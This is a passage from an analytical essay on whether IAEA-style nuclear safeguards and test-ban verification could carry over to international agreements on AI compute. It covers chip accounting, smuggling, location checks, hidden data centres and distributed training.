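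Accounting also can't establish where missing material went. *NPT safeguards fundamentals* gives an invented example in which inspectors had verified 100 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent at a site. After an attack, the state declares 25 kg and reports the other 75 kg as lost. Inspectors can confirm the 25 kg, but they can only ask about the rest and decide whether they believe the answers. The missing uranium would contain 45 kg of uranium-235, almost two significant quantities.

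### The same sum for chips

A data centre would be a natural balance area. If it starts the year with 100,000 chips, receives 20,000, sells 5,000 and scraps 2,000, inspectors should find 113,000. If they find 112,400, then 600 are missing. Measurement error can't explain the shortfall, because chips are counted individually and each can carry its own serial number.

One way to judge how many missing chips would matter is to calculate how many it takes to train a model at a legal threshold, such as California's 10²⁶ FLOP. Nvidia, which designs most of the world's AI chips, rates its 2022 H100 chip at about 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 16-bit numbers. Training typically achieves around 40 per cent of that, or 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second. In a 90-day training run, or about 7.8 million seconds, one chip therefore contributes 3.1 × 10²¹ FLOP, and reaching the threshold takes about 32,000 chips.

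If a country or company has a million such chips and loses track of 1 per cent, 10,000 are missing, nearly a third of what the run needs. Losing the same number of newer chips is more serious, because Nvidia's Blackwell generation performs a little over twice as many operations per second, and double that if developers train with less precise 8-bit numbers.

| Chip | Useful FLOP per second | Chips for 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days | Share of that run 10,000 lost chips could do |
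|---|---|---|---|
| H100, 16-bit | 4 × 10¹⁴ | 32,000 | 31% |
| Blackwell, 16-bit | 9 × 10¹⁴ | 14,000 | 70% |
| Blackwell, 8-bit | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ | 7,000 | 140% |

A count of AI chips has to weight them by performance, much as the IAEA treats a kilogram of highly enriched uranium differently from a kilogram of natural uranium. It also needs a target time for detecting missing chips. The 10,000 missing H100s could finish the training run on their own in about 290 days, while 100,000 would need about 29. An annual check might catch the smaller group just before it finished, but would probably be far too late for the larger one.

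These numbers will also go out of date, unlike the 8 kg for plutonium. If better methods cut the compute for a given set of abilities to a third each year, as in the earlier example, a model that takes 14,000 Blackwell chips today would take about 1,600 in two years. An agreement to keep everyone below a fixed level of capability would therefore need an increasingly exact count. The count could be less exact if the agreement aimed only to stop anyone from secretly overtaking the leaders, because the leaders' runs keep growing. A run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 140,000 Blackwells, so 10,000 lost chips would supply only 7 per cent of the compute.

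The 1 per cent loss is an assumption, and the true figure could be much lower in a well-run data centre. The most likely way to hide diverted chips is probably to report them as failed. If 3 per cent of a million chips fail each year, 30,000 are written off legitimately, and an operator could write off working chips as well and sell them. The IAEA lists the same method for nuclear plants, where an operator exaggerates how much material went to waste. The agency therefore keeps waste under safeguards until nobody could practically recover the material. For chips, the equivalent would be for inspectors to watch the operator shred the ones written off.

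### Where chips are easier to count, and where they are harder

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim, Belfield and colleagues, 2024) makes what has become the standard case for regulating compute, which is that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and that very few companies make the chips. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) explains the first three properties. Compute is detectable because large training runs need buildings that use a lot of power, excludable because governments can deny people access to advanced chips, and quantifiable because FLOP is a measurable proxy for capability. Uranium has similar properties, which makes the comparison appealing.

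Chips are easier to account for than uranium in several ways. They don't flow through pipes or stick to filters. Almost all advanced AI chips come from a handful of factories, most of them in Taiwan, so an accountant could record each chip as it leaves the factory and track it from there. A dangerous number of chips is also bulky, even though each chip is small. Eight kilograms of plutonium metal takes up less than half a litre, while the 32,000 H100s in the example fill 4,000 servers, which together weigh more than 500 tonnes.

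But smugglers don't need to move all 4,000 at once. A server fits in a van, and chips give off no radiation, so a customs officer has nothing to scan for that would distinguish it from other electronics. Private companies own most AI chips and resell them when a newer model appears, whereas separated plutonium rarely changes hands and governments watch it when it does. Chips also have a great many harmless uses. The same hardware can train a frontier model, forecast the weather or run a shop's chatbot, so its presence in a building proves very little. (Checking what chips compute is a separate problem, closer to the verification of nuclear test limits.)

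Sastry and colleagues note that falling compute requirements limit what controls on chips can achieve. They also warn that poorly designed controls could damage privacy and concentrate power. Nuclear accounting hardly raises these concerns, because ordinary businesses don't use plutonium.

Remote access may be a more important difference than any of these. A company can rent time on a data centre abroad and send its work over the internet, but a state can't use another state's uranium remotely. A perfectly accurate count could therefore find every chip in its approved place while someone in another country trained a model on them. Inspectors would need to know who the customers are as well as where the chips are. Ansari notes that cloud companies already collect much of the relevant data for billing, but a customer can split a job among several companies, each of which sees only its own part.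 Chip accounting also can't control a trained model once someone has copied its weights.

### Which of the IAEA's tools might fit

Krawec makes the comparison in more detail than most authors. She lists 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate a state's nuclear programme and looks for an AI counterpart to each, both for model development and for compute. For each counterpart, she asks how technically difficult it would be, whether it would need several countries to cooperate, who would want it, and how soon it could start. Three examples show how widely her answers vary.

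She gives her highest grade to a database of public information. The IAEA's version searches news, scientific papers, company announcements and social media twice a day, labels what it finds by country and facility, and passes the results to analysts, who remove the errors. An AI version could track model releases, patents and hardware shipments. Independent researchers could build it without permission from a government or developer.

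Voluntary reporting gets a medium grade. States can tell the IAEA more than their agreements require, for example about exports of uranium ore concentrate, and can report monthly instead of yearly. AI developers similarly publish "system cards" on a new model's abilities and risks. Krawec would have them add summaries of compute use, reports of misuse and announcements that they have taken part in outside audits. Such reporting depends on the companies' goodwill, though she thinks the threat of legislation might encourage it.

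Krawec gives the physical inventory list a low grade. Its AI counterpart would be a confidential report of all the hardware in a data centre, including chips, memory, networking and cooling equipment. Krawec considers the idea sound but unlikely to be adopted soon, because it requires an international body with the power to demand the report.

Her grades measure how soon someone could introduce a tool, and in these three examples, the sooner a tool could be introduced, the less it would reveal. A database of public information would miss any chips that nobody writes about, and a voluntary report contains only what the company chose to include. Only the inventory would let an inspector calculate a balance. Its grade is low because there is no authority, not because of any technical obstacle, so it passes the narrower test of whether a tool would work if governments agreed to it. The easier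 tools would still be worth having alongside it. Krawec stresses that the IAEA's strength comes from comparing sources, so a false declaration has to match trade records, satellite images and the inspector's own count to go undetected.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) considers agreements on AI training that uses thousands of specialised chips. For each objection that states would probably raise, he looks for a nuclear agreement that faced a similar or greater difficulty and still worked.

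The first objection is secrecy. States may not want to reveal where their data centres are, but nearly all of them have told the IAEA where their nuclear facilities are, and the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. The second objection is cost. Baker roughly estimates that inspecting chips would directly cost no more than states already accept for nuclear inspections, provided that the rules cover only large-scale development in data centres and that consumer chips can't be used to get around them. The third objection is that no such system exists and officials have no legal authority to run one. Baker replies that every strong nuclear inspection system grew out of a weaker one. The IAEA began with research reactors, and the superpowers inspected each other's medium-range missiles before the more sensitive long-range ones.

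Baker concludes that, with preparation, the difficulties would be no greater than those governments have handled before. That preparation would be demanding. Governments or companies would have to develop secure and affordable ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' secrets, and set up a limited system early that they could expand quickly. Baker also admits that states are likely to accept less expense and intrusion for AI than for nuclear weapons, at least until they take the risk as seriously. His precedents show that governments have tolerated each burden in some agreement, but not that they would tolerate all of them together for a technology their companies sell.

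Three years later, the technical preparation is still far from complete. Ansari rates 20 hardware mechanisms and finds that the ones a treaty most needs are the least developed. He cites an estimate that meters built into chips to count their operations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. That would be 2031 at the earliest, well after many forecasters expect AI to transform AI research. He also warns that chipmaking won't always be this concentrated, so factories may become a less useful place to start counting chips. But he thinks the hardware doesn't need to be tamper-proof. Like the IAEA's seals, it would only need to show evidence of tampering.

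A plain inventory does not need these meters. It could start with serial numbers and site visits, and states could add meters as they became available.

### Smuggling and rules on chip location

The United States already has an incomplete version of chip accounting, because it restricts exports of advanced chips to China and wants to know whether buyers elsewhere pass them on, as some evidently do. On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China, but said Nvidia had obeyed the export rules (Mollman (2026), *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had never acknowledged the smuggling before.

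Nobody knows how many chips are smuggled. The best-known estimate, from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), is that around 140,000 were smuggled into China in 2024, though the number could be anywhere from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. For more recent years, the evidence comes mainly from prosecutions. In March 2026, the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally moving servers and other AI technology worth $2.5 billion to China, according to a Chinese-language report by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026). If a chip and its share of a server cost about $50,000, $2.5 billion would buy roughly 50,000 chips, more than enough for the 10²⁶ FLOP run in the example even if they were all H100s.

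The low end of the 2024 range is equivalent to a third of such a run, and the middle to more than four runs. In nuclear terms, the uncertainty alone amounts to several significant quantities, as at the plutonium plant. The plant's uncertainty comes from small errors in measuring all the material, whereas the uncertainty about chips arises because nobody takes an inventory of them.

Congress is close to requiring checks on advanced chips after they leave the country. The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department order these checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the options as inspections of facilities, statements by companies, or signals from the chips. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible".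 A congressman who sponsors the bill says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could track its chips.

Senator Tim Scott, who chairs the Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to attach the Act and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill, also on 3 December. One of the other two would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and restrict Chinese companies' remote use of such chips abroad (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so the three bills will probably become law, but they had not by 4 December.

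On 30 November, Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" (newer companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence software (Martin (2026), *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their location from server data and signal travel times. Nvidia also plans physical checks on site, according to Udinmwen (2026), *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

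The timing method relies on the speed of a signal in optical fibre, which is about 200 km per millisecond. If a trusted computer sends a chip a request and gets the response back within a millisecond, the chip is at most 100 km away. A smuggler can delay the response but can't make it arrive faster than light allows, so a chip in China can't pass for one in Malaysia. (The smuggler could try to extract the chip's secret key and leave a cheap computer in Malaysia to respond for it, so the key needs good protection.) The Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimates that the method is accurate to about 20 miles at best in practice, according to Voltgrid News in *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is usually enough to identify the country, but not the building. A chip that stops responding may be in China, broken or switched off, so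 someone still has to check in person.

The Chip Security Act is weaker than IAEA practice on inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that a House committee passed in March, which lists "periodic on-site audits or inventories" as one of several acceptable mechanisms. The Commerce Department could choose another and never send an inspector. Rehman, who says she has no legal background, objects that operators who know when a visit is coming can move chips beforehand, and that the government would have up to a year to impose the requirement. The first objection is a good one, because the IAEA warns that operators may borrow material from another plant during an inspection, and it uses short-notice random visits in some states. Serial numbers would make this harder to do with chips, as long as inspectors compare the lists from different sites.

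A larger difference is who does the counting. Under safeguards, states submit their own material to an international agency. The American rules track exported chips for one government, with much of the data going through the company that sold them, and they leave out chips in American data centres and those China makes for itself. Beijing has already denounced the three bills as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A treaty would need records that both sides could inspect, including those of the United States.

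Material accounting carries over to chips in declared data centres, where serial numbers allow a more exact count than is possible at a plutonium plant. It carries over only partly to chips elsewhere, because resale and smuggling have already left tens of thousands of them, and probably many more, unaccounted for. Accounting alone also can't solve the problem of undeclared sites where these chips might end up.

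## Undeclared facilities: Iraq, Iran and hidden data centres

Inspectors check whether a state's declaration is correct by visiting the sites it lists and comparing what is there with the declared figures. To check whether it is complete, they have to look for things the state left out. If a state declares 113,000 AI chips and inspectors count 113,000, the declaration is correct, but another 20,000 may be running in a building the state never mentioned. Inspectors cannsearch a whole country for such a building, so they look for the traces it would leave and grow more confident that it does not exist the longer they find none.

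### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Until 1991 the IAEA mostly checked that states' declarations were correct. Iraq belonged to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them. About twice a year inspectors visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, measured the reactor fuel and found all of it present. Meanwhile Iraq employed thousands of people in a secret enrichment programme. Some of them worked on the same site, in other buildings that the inspectors had no routine right to enter.

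After Iraq lost the Gulf War, the UN Security Council required it to admit inspectors anywhere. In June 1991 guards at a military base near Fallujah kept an inspection team waiting at the gate. Some of the team climbed a water tower and photographed a convoy of lorries leaving. The lorries were carrying parts of calutrons, machines that separate out uranium-235 by sending a beam of uranium through a magnetic field, where the lighter uranium-235 curves more sharply than the rest. The United States had used calutrons for the Hiroshima bomb and then abandoned them as wasteful, so few people were looking for them in Iraq. Iraq admitted to its calutron programme the next month.

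From 1992, the IAEA's member states asked each other to report a new plant as soon as they decided to build it. The old rule required only 180 days' notice before nuclear material arrived. In 1997 they approved the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement that more than 140 states have since brought into force. A state that accepts it also declares every building on its nuclear sites and activities that involve little or no nuclear material, such as uranium mining, centrifuge manufacturing and related research. Inspectors can visit at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. A state that wants to hide an enrichment plant therefore also has to hide the centrifuge workshop and the source of the uranium, and keep all its other declarations consistent with the lie.

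The Protocol also lets inspectors take swipe samples in many more places. Small amounts of uranium gas escape when workers connect and disconnect cylinders. The gas reacts with moisture in the air and settles as dust that is very hard to remove completely. Inspectors wipe surfaces with squares of cotton cloth and send the cloths to laboratories, where technicians pick out single particles and measure the uranium in each. A particle of uranium oxide a thousandth of a millimetre across weighs about six trillionths of a gram, but it contains about 13 billion uranium atoms, enough to measure the share of uranium-235. Technicians measure particles individually because an average over the whole cloth could hide the evidence. If one particle in a thousand is enriched to 60 per cent and the rest are natural uranium, the average is 0.77 per cent, barely above the natural 0.71.

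In 1992 such samples indicated that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. Samples can also mislead. Inspectors found highly enriched uranium particles in Iran in 2003, but most turned out to have come in on second-hand centrifuge parts from Pakistan. A particle proves that enriched uranium was once there, but not how much or who made it.

### Iran since June 2025

Iran signed the Additional Protocol in 2003 but never ratified it, and stopped applying it in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement because, since 2019, Iran had not properly explained nuclear material and activities at several places it had never declared. In *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA*, Alvira stresses that this finding did not prove a secret weapons programme. States have never agreed on a definition of non-compliance,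 and the IAEA only has to find signs that material may have been diverted, not determine the state's purpose.

On the same day, Iran told the IAEA about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan, and inspectors arranged to visit on 13 June. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear sites that day. The United States joined the attacks on 22 June, and they ended two days later. The inspectors never saw the plant, and by the end of the month the IAEA had withdrawn them all from the country.

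The IAEA's last estimate, reported in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (4 June 2026), is that Iran had 9,874.9 kg of enriched uranium on the day the bombing began. Most of it was enriched to 5 per cent or less, but 440.9 kg was enriched to up to 60 per cent, and inspectors had verified all but 8 kg of that. The 440.9 kg contained up to 265 kg of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities. The IAEA says it can no longer give the size, composition or whereabouts of the stockpile.

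Inspectors regained access to part of Iran's programme. In September 2025 Iran and the IAEA agreed in Cairo on procedures for all declared sites, but Iran cancelled the agreement on 20 November, the day the agency's board passed a resolution demanding details of Iran's uranium. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February, reports that inspectors had still made at least one visit to every declared facility that had not been bombed, except an unfinished power station with no nuclear material. Iran had not let them into any of the bombed ones. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, and verification stopped.

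Since then inspectors have reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and again on 12–15 September. The Associated Press's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026) reports that Iran refuses to discuss further inspections while the American president threatens its nuclear sites. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November the IAEA still did not know exactly where the Isfahan plant was or whether it held nuclear material. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling", according to Murphy's *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (2026).

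The IAEA can detect a violation and report it to the Security Council, but, as Wasil explains, it cannot punish anyone. Its reports in the 2000s led to sanctions and eventually to a deal that limited Iran's programme, but the United States left the deal in 2018. In 2025 Israel attacked Iran a day after the board's finding, and Alvira cites reports that it timed the strikes to follow the vote. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's known enrichment plants, but it also ended the inspections that could have established what was left. On 10 June 2026 the board passed a resolution, also published as *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), by 21 votes to 3 with 10 abstentions. In it, the board told Iran to provide the information and access it had withheld for a year, which Iran has not done.

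The knowledge lost in the meantime will be hard to recover, because earlier measurements are of little use once nobody is monitoring the material. The IAEA is supposed to check Iran's highly enriched uranium every month, but has not done so for almost 18 months. In February, satellite images showed vehicles regularly visiting the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored uranium enriched to 20 and 60 per cent, but not what they were doing there.

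Centrifuges are a worse problem because inspectors lost access to the workshops that make them in February 2021, more than four years before the first bombs fell. Even if Iran opened every workshop and displayed all the centrifuges inside, inspectors would have no production records of their own to check the number against. They could verify the centrifuges Iran showed them but would have little way of knowing whether there were others.

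### What would give a data centre away

AI inspectors would have no equivalent of the swipe sample, because a data centre keeps no trace of the models trained there once its operators have erased the files. They would have to find a hidden data centre by tracing its construction and supplies, or by detecting it while it was running.

A running data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, which cooling equipment has to remove. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* describes this equipment as a key reason researchers can find large data centres in satellite images. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) works out how this changes with size. The last column below uses the H100's useful speed from the earlier chip calculations.

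| Size in H100 equivalents | Power | What the cooling looks like from outside | Time to do 10²⁶ FLOP alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or a large chiller plant, odd on such a small building | 290 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Chillers like those on a hospital or supermarket | 8 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units on a 12-metre container | 79 years |

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably find sites above about 10 MW but may miss smaller ones. The figure comes from a single test, in which a computer classifier recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four below it. Four is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies may do considerably better. They found Iran's Fordow plant, built inside a mountain, before Iran declared it in 2009. But nobody was trying to hide the data centres in the test. If a state did try, Koopmanschap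 and Barten think inspectors could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100 equivalents, although the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Electricity records could help reveal hidden data centres, which draw almost the same power day and night, unlike most businesses. But refrigerated warehouses, some factories and cryptocurrency mines also draw steady power, and the US government has identified 137 such mines with a combined capacity of about 10,000 MW. The records would come from utilities, which a cheating government could pressure. It could even power a data centre without using the grid. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, point out that the US Navy has at least 100 reactors, each able to supply tens of megawatts or more.

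Purchases are harder to disguise. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work would leave around a million unaccounted for. That is a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster, but it is a high one, since a million H100s in one place could do 10²⁶ FLOP in three days. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests also asking the suppliers of other specialised data centre equipment for their records, and checking declared data centres for hidden rooms, a rule that would have helped the inspectors at Tuwaitha.

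According to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*, Epoch AI warns that even a perfect analysis of a data centre may not reveal who is using it.

The people working on a secret AI project might give it away. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed that they were working on a bomb. Well-known AI researchers who suddenly stopped appearing at conferences would attract similar attention. Scher and Thiergart also think whistleblower programmes and staff interviews would work well, and Wasil credits Iranian whistleblowers with exposing the country's secret nuclear programme in the early 2000s. But Iraq's nuclear programme stayed largely hidden for years, although thousands of people worked on it. A secret AI project might need far fewer people, and fewer still as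 AI takes over more of the research.

### Splitting a training run

All these estimates would change if a cheat didn't need a large data centre. Scher and Thiergart imagine the violator as a state that spends billions of dollars on AI and perhaps billions more on evading inspection. They warn against assuming that such a state will train models the way companies do, since companies often choose a method only because it is cheaper. They think a state could probably hide a site with 5,000 chips, which would draw about 6 MW, the power used by about 5,500 American homes. Sites with more than 50,000 chips might be detectable. But advances in distributed training, in which separate data centres work on one model, could let 20 hidden sites of 5,000 chips do the work of one site with 100,000.

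The obstacle to training across several sites is communication. In ordinary training, all the chips share results after every step so that each continues from the same weights. For a model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, every site would have to send two terabytes per step, which takes 160 seconds over a connection of 100 gigabits per second. If a step takes 10 seconds, the chips spend nearly all their time waiting. If each site instead trains by itself for 500 steps and then shares the accumulated changes, the sites work for 5,000 seconds between exchanges and spend only a few per cent of their time waiting. However, the copies of the model diverge between exchanges, so the averaged model learns less from each operation and training takes more compute.

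Nobody knows how large this penalty would be for a frontier model trained over 20 sites. Scher and Thiergart use 30 per cent as an example and note that a state could easily bear it. By the earlier calculation, a 90-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP needs 32,000 H100s, which a 30 per cent penalty raises to about 42,000. These would fit in nine sites of up to 5,000 each, all below the size at which satellites are known to detect data centres.

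This comparison leaves out a drawback of splitting the run. Inspectors need to find only one of the sites to expose the violation.

| Chance of finding any given site | Chance of finding at least one of 20 |
|---|---|
| 1% | 18% |
| 2% | 33% |
| 5% | 64% |
| 10% | 88% |

These odds assume that each site is discovered independently, which is too optimistic for satellites. If one small site looks like a supermarket from above, the other 19 probably do too. The assumption is more reasonable for leaks, accidents and suspicious neighbours, and a large secret network creates more chances for each of these. A state might therefore prefer four or five medium-sized sites to 20 small ones.

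How much this matters depends on where a treaty sets its limit. Koopmanschap and Barten compare four proposals that would ban training runs above limits between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. A 90-day run of 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 320,000 H100s, which would be very hard to conceal even if they were split across sites. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP over the same period takes about 320, which a state could put in four shipping containers. Looking for buildings could therefore help enforce the highest limit but would be nearly useless for the lowest. Better training methods would also force the limit steadily down, towards the level where detection fails.

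For these reasons Scher and Thiergart would track chips from the factory onwards and treat the search for secret buildings as a supplement. They rate dozens of mechanisms by feasibility and development time. A registry of who owns chips and where they are could start within a year if governments wanted it, with inspectors counting a random sample at each site. Chips that securely report their own location would take at least two years to develop. They also like the idea of capping the data that can flow in and out of small groups of chips. A group of 128, for example, could still answer users' questions, which takes little bandwidth, but could not efficiently join a training run elsewhere. The cap would stop declared data centres from secretly contributing to a distributed run, but it would not affect chips that inspectors don't know about.

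If tracking chips from the factory worked, no new ones could disappear, so completeness would mainly be a problem at the start. Inspectors would only have to find the chips that states had failed to declare when they joined, but that would still be hard with perhaps a million chips missing.

### Would an IAEA for AI have helped?

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, wrote *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* during the bombing of Iran in June 2025. He argues that such an agency would need access to the world's largest data centres and enough credibility for all sides to accept its findings. He supports the idea, and thinks chips would be easier to monitor than nuclear material because so few companies can make them. The agency could check compliance with minimum safety standards, since hardly any government wants AI to escape control or help someone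 build a biological weapon. But in his view the IAEA largely had access and credibility already, and war still broke out even though almost nobody doubted its main conclusions about Iran.

The IAEA had less access than this suggests. Inspectors knew the amount of Iran's declared uranium almost to the kilogram, but Iran had not applied the Additional Protocol or let them into its centrifuge workshops since 2021. The IAEA says it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material until Iran applies the Protocol. Iran is therefore partly a case of inspectors lacking access, which makes it weaker evidence of what happens when they have it. Brundage thinks it plausible that the 2015 deal, which combined close inspection with limits on enrichment, would have prevented the crisis if it had survived. His conclusion still stands, because inspectors could not stop the United States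 from abandoning the deal or Iran from withdrawing their access.

He also expects a "last mile" problem. Inspectors could see that Iran was enriching uranium on a large scale, but not whether its leaders had decided to build a bomb, and the American and Israeli governments apparently disagreed about that. Similarly, an agency might track the ten largest data centres but not the top thousand, or might not notice that a company had switched off an important safety feature. The evidence on small sites supports him on this point.

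Brundage's other worry is breakout time, the time between deciding to build a weapon and having one. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran's at around a year, long enough to negotiate. He thinks it could be hours, minutes or even seconds for some dangerous changes in AI. His estimate seems right for an existing model, since its owner might only have to remove a safeguard or give it a forbidden task. It is too pessimistic for a new frontier model, which takes weeks or months to train, so an agency that found the site early could still give a useful warning.

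A break in inspectors' access would be more damaging with AI than it has been in Iran. A government could shut inspectors out of a site with 100,000 H100s for a month, long enough for a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP. When they returned, the inspectors could find every chip in place and still not know whether the site had trained a forbidden model. Bombing the site afterwards would not help much, because a copy of the weights could be stored elsewhere.

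The search for undeclared facilities carries over only to the largest training runs, which still need buildings that satellites can find. For smaller runs or runs split among many sites, inspectors would depend on chip records and informants.

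## The nuclear test ban: verifying a limit without giving away secrets

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Instruments abroad could detect a tremor in the Soviet Union, but the readings didn't always show whether an earthquake or an explosion had caused it. The United States therefore wanted to send inspectors to some of the suspicious sites. It asked for seven visits a year, and the Soviet Union offered three.

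Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, describes both numbers as political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept. Neither came from seismology. Burr and Montford (2003), in *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963*, report that the Americans had started at 20 visits, enough to check a fifth of the unidentified tremors on Soviet territory, which implies about 100 such tremors a year. Suppose five were secret tests and inspectors chose sites at random. They would have a 68 per cent chance of reaching at least one of the five with 20 visits, 31 per cent with seven, and 14 per cent with three. Real inspectors would pick the most suspicious tremors and do better, but these odds give no reason to treat seven visits as adequate and three as inadequate. Kennedy was willing to consider six or even five.

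Khrushchev disliked having any foreign inspectors. He later wrote that they "would have discovered that we were in a relatively weak position". His suspicion had some basis, since President Eisenhower had seen inspections partly as a way to open up Soviet society. On 15 July 1963 Khrushchev withdrew even the offer of two or three visits, according to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*. Three weeks later the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain signed a treaty that needed no inspectors. It bans tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but the superpowers went on testing underground for almost three more decades.

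### Telling an explosion from an earthquake

An underground explosion pushes rock outwards in all directions, whereas in an earthquake two blocks of rock slip past each other. Both send out P waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock, and S waves, which shake it from side to side. Because an explosion produces mostly P waves while an earthquake produces strong S waves, seismologists compare the strength of the two on the same recording. They also estimate depth from waves that bounce off the surface. Nobody can put a bomb 20 kilometres down, so a tremor from that depth must be an earthquake.

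These methods get worse as explosions get smaller and their waves disappear into background noise. They also can't distinguish a nuclear explosion from a chemical one of the same size in a mine. To tell them apart, investigators need radioactive traces, such as xenon gas that has leaked through cracks in the rock, or a visit to the site.

A state could also try to muffle its test by setting it off in a large underground cavity, a method called cavity decoupling. A bomb in a tight hole crushes the rock around it, but in a large cavity the hot gas expands until it is too weak to crush the walls. They flex and spring back, which sends out a much smaller wave. In 1966 American scientists set off a 380-ton nuclear explosion in a salt cavity in Mississippi, and its signal was about 70 times weaker than a tight explosion would have produced. At that ratio a five-kiloton test would look like one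 of about 70 tons. But the cavity would have to be more than 80 metres across, and the state would have to dispose of some 700,000 tonnes of salt secretly. The National Research Council's *The Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (2012) cites an earlier assessment that muffling a test, or hiding it among mining explosions, would be difficult and would carry a significant risk of detection at all but very low yields.

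States agreed on a complete ban in 1996, but it is not in force because nine countries that must ratify it have not done so. Its monitoring network is mostly running anyway. The network's design includes 170 seismic stations, as well as stations that detect sound in the oceans and the air and others that sample the air for radioactivity. The treaty's organisation, the CTBTO (2026), says the network can detect explosions of about 500 tonnes or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb. In 1958 an international conference of experts had expected a network of 170 posts to detect 90 per cent of underground tests down to five kilotons, which is ten times the CTBTO's threshold.

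It is harder to tell whether a test took place if its yield was below 500 tonnes. In February 2026, in response to reports of a possible test in June 2020 with a yield in the hundreds of tonnes, the CTBTO said its network had detected nothing consistent with one. The treaty provides ways to investigate smaller explosions, including site visits, but nobody can use them until the treaty enters into force.

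Analysts disagree about whether this is good enough. The Heritage Foundation's *International Monitoring System as a Nuclear Test Verification Tool* calls the network insufficient because the treaty allows no yield at all, a standard no instrument will ever meet. Gallagher, in *The Politics of Verification*, studied American debates from Eisenhower to Clinton and concluded that Washington's assumptions about verification made stable agreements harder to reach. Daley uses her work to explain the dispute over muffled tests. Muffling was a real possibility, but opponents of a ban assumed the geology and engineering most favourable to a cheat, while supporters stressed how hard it would be and what would happen to a state that was caught. Defense Secretary Robert McNamara more usefully compared the danger the United States would face with a test ban and without one, and he thought it would be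 greater without one.

Limits on AI would be harder to verify than a nuclear test ban. A tester can't stop an explosion from sending a signal through the ground that anyone with a seismometer can detect. From outside a data centre, an observer can tell little more than that it is using power. Ansari reports that software can distinguish AI training from other computing with 95 per cent accuracy, but the software relies partly on data from inside the cluster, and nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. If it checked 10,000 large jobs and got 5 per cent wrong, inspectors would have 500 mistakes to sort out. A developer can also rewrite a program to look like a different one, whereas nobody can make a bomb shake the ground the way an earthquake does. Inspectors would therefore need operators to give them access inside the data centre, which is the kind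 of access the superpowers couldn't agree on in 1963.

### Access that reassures also exposes

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that this problem is the main obstacle to arms control in general. Monitoring has to reveal enough that a state expects to be caught if it cheats, but not so much that the other side would rather exploit what it has learned, for example by attacking, than keep the agreement.

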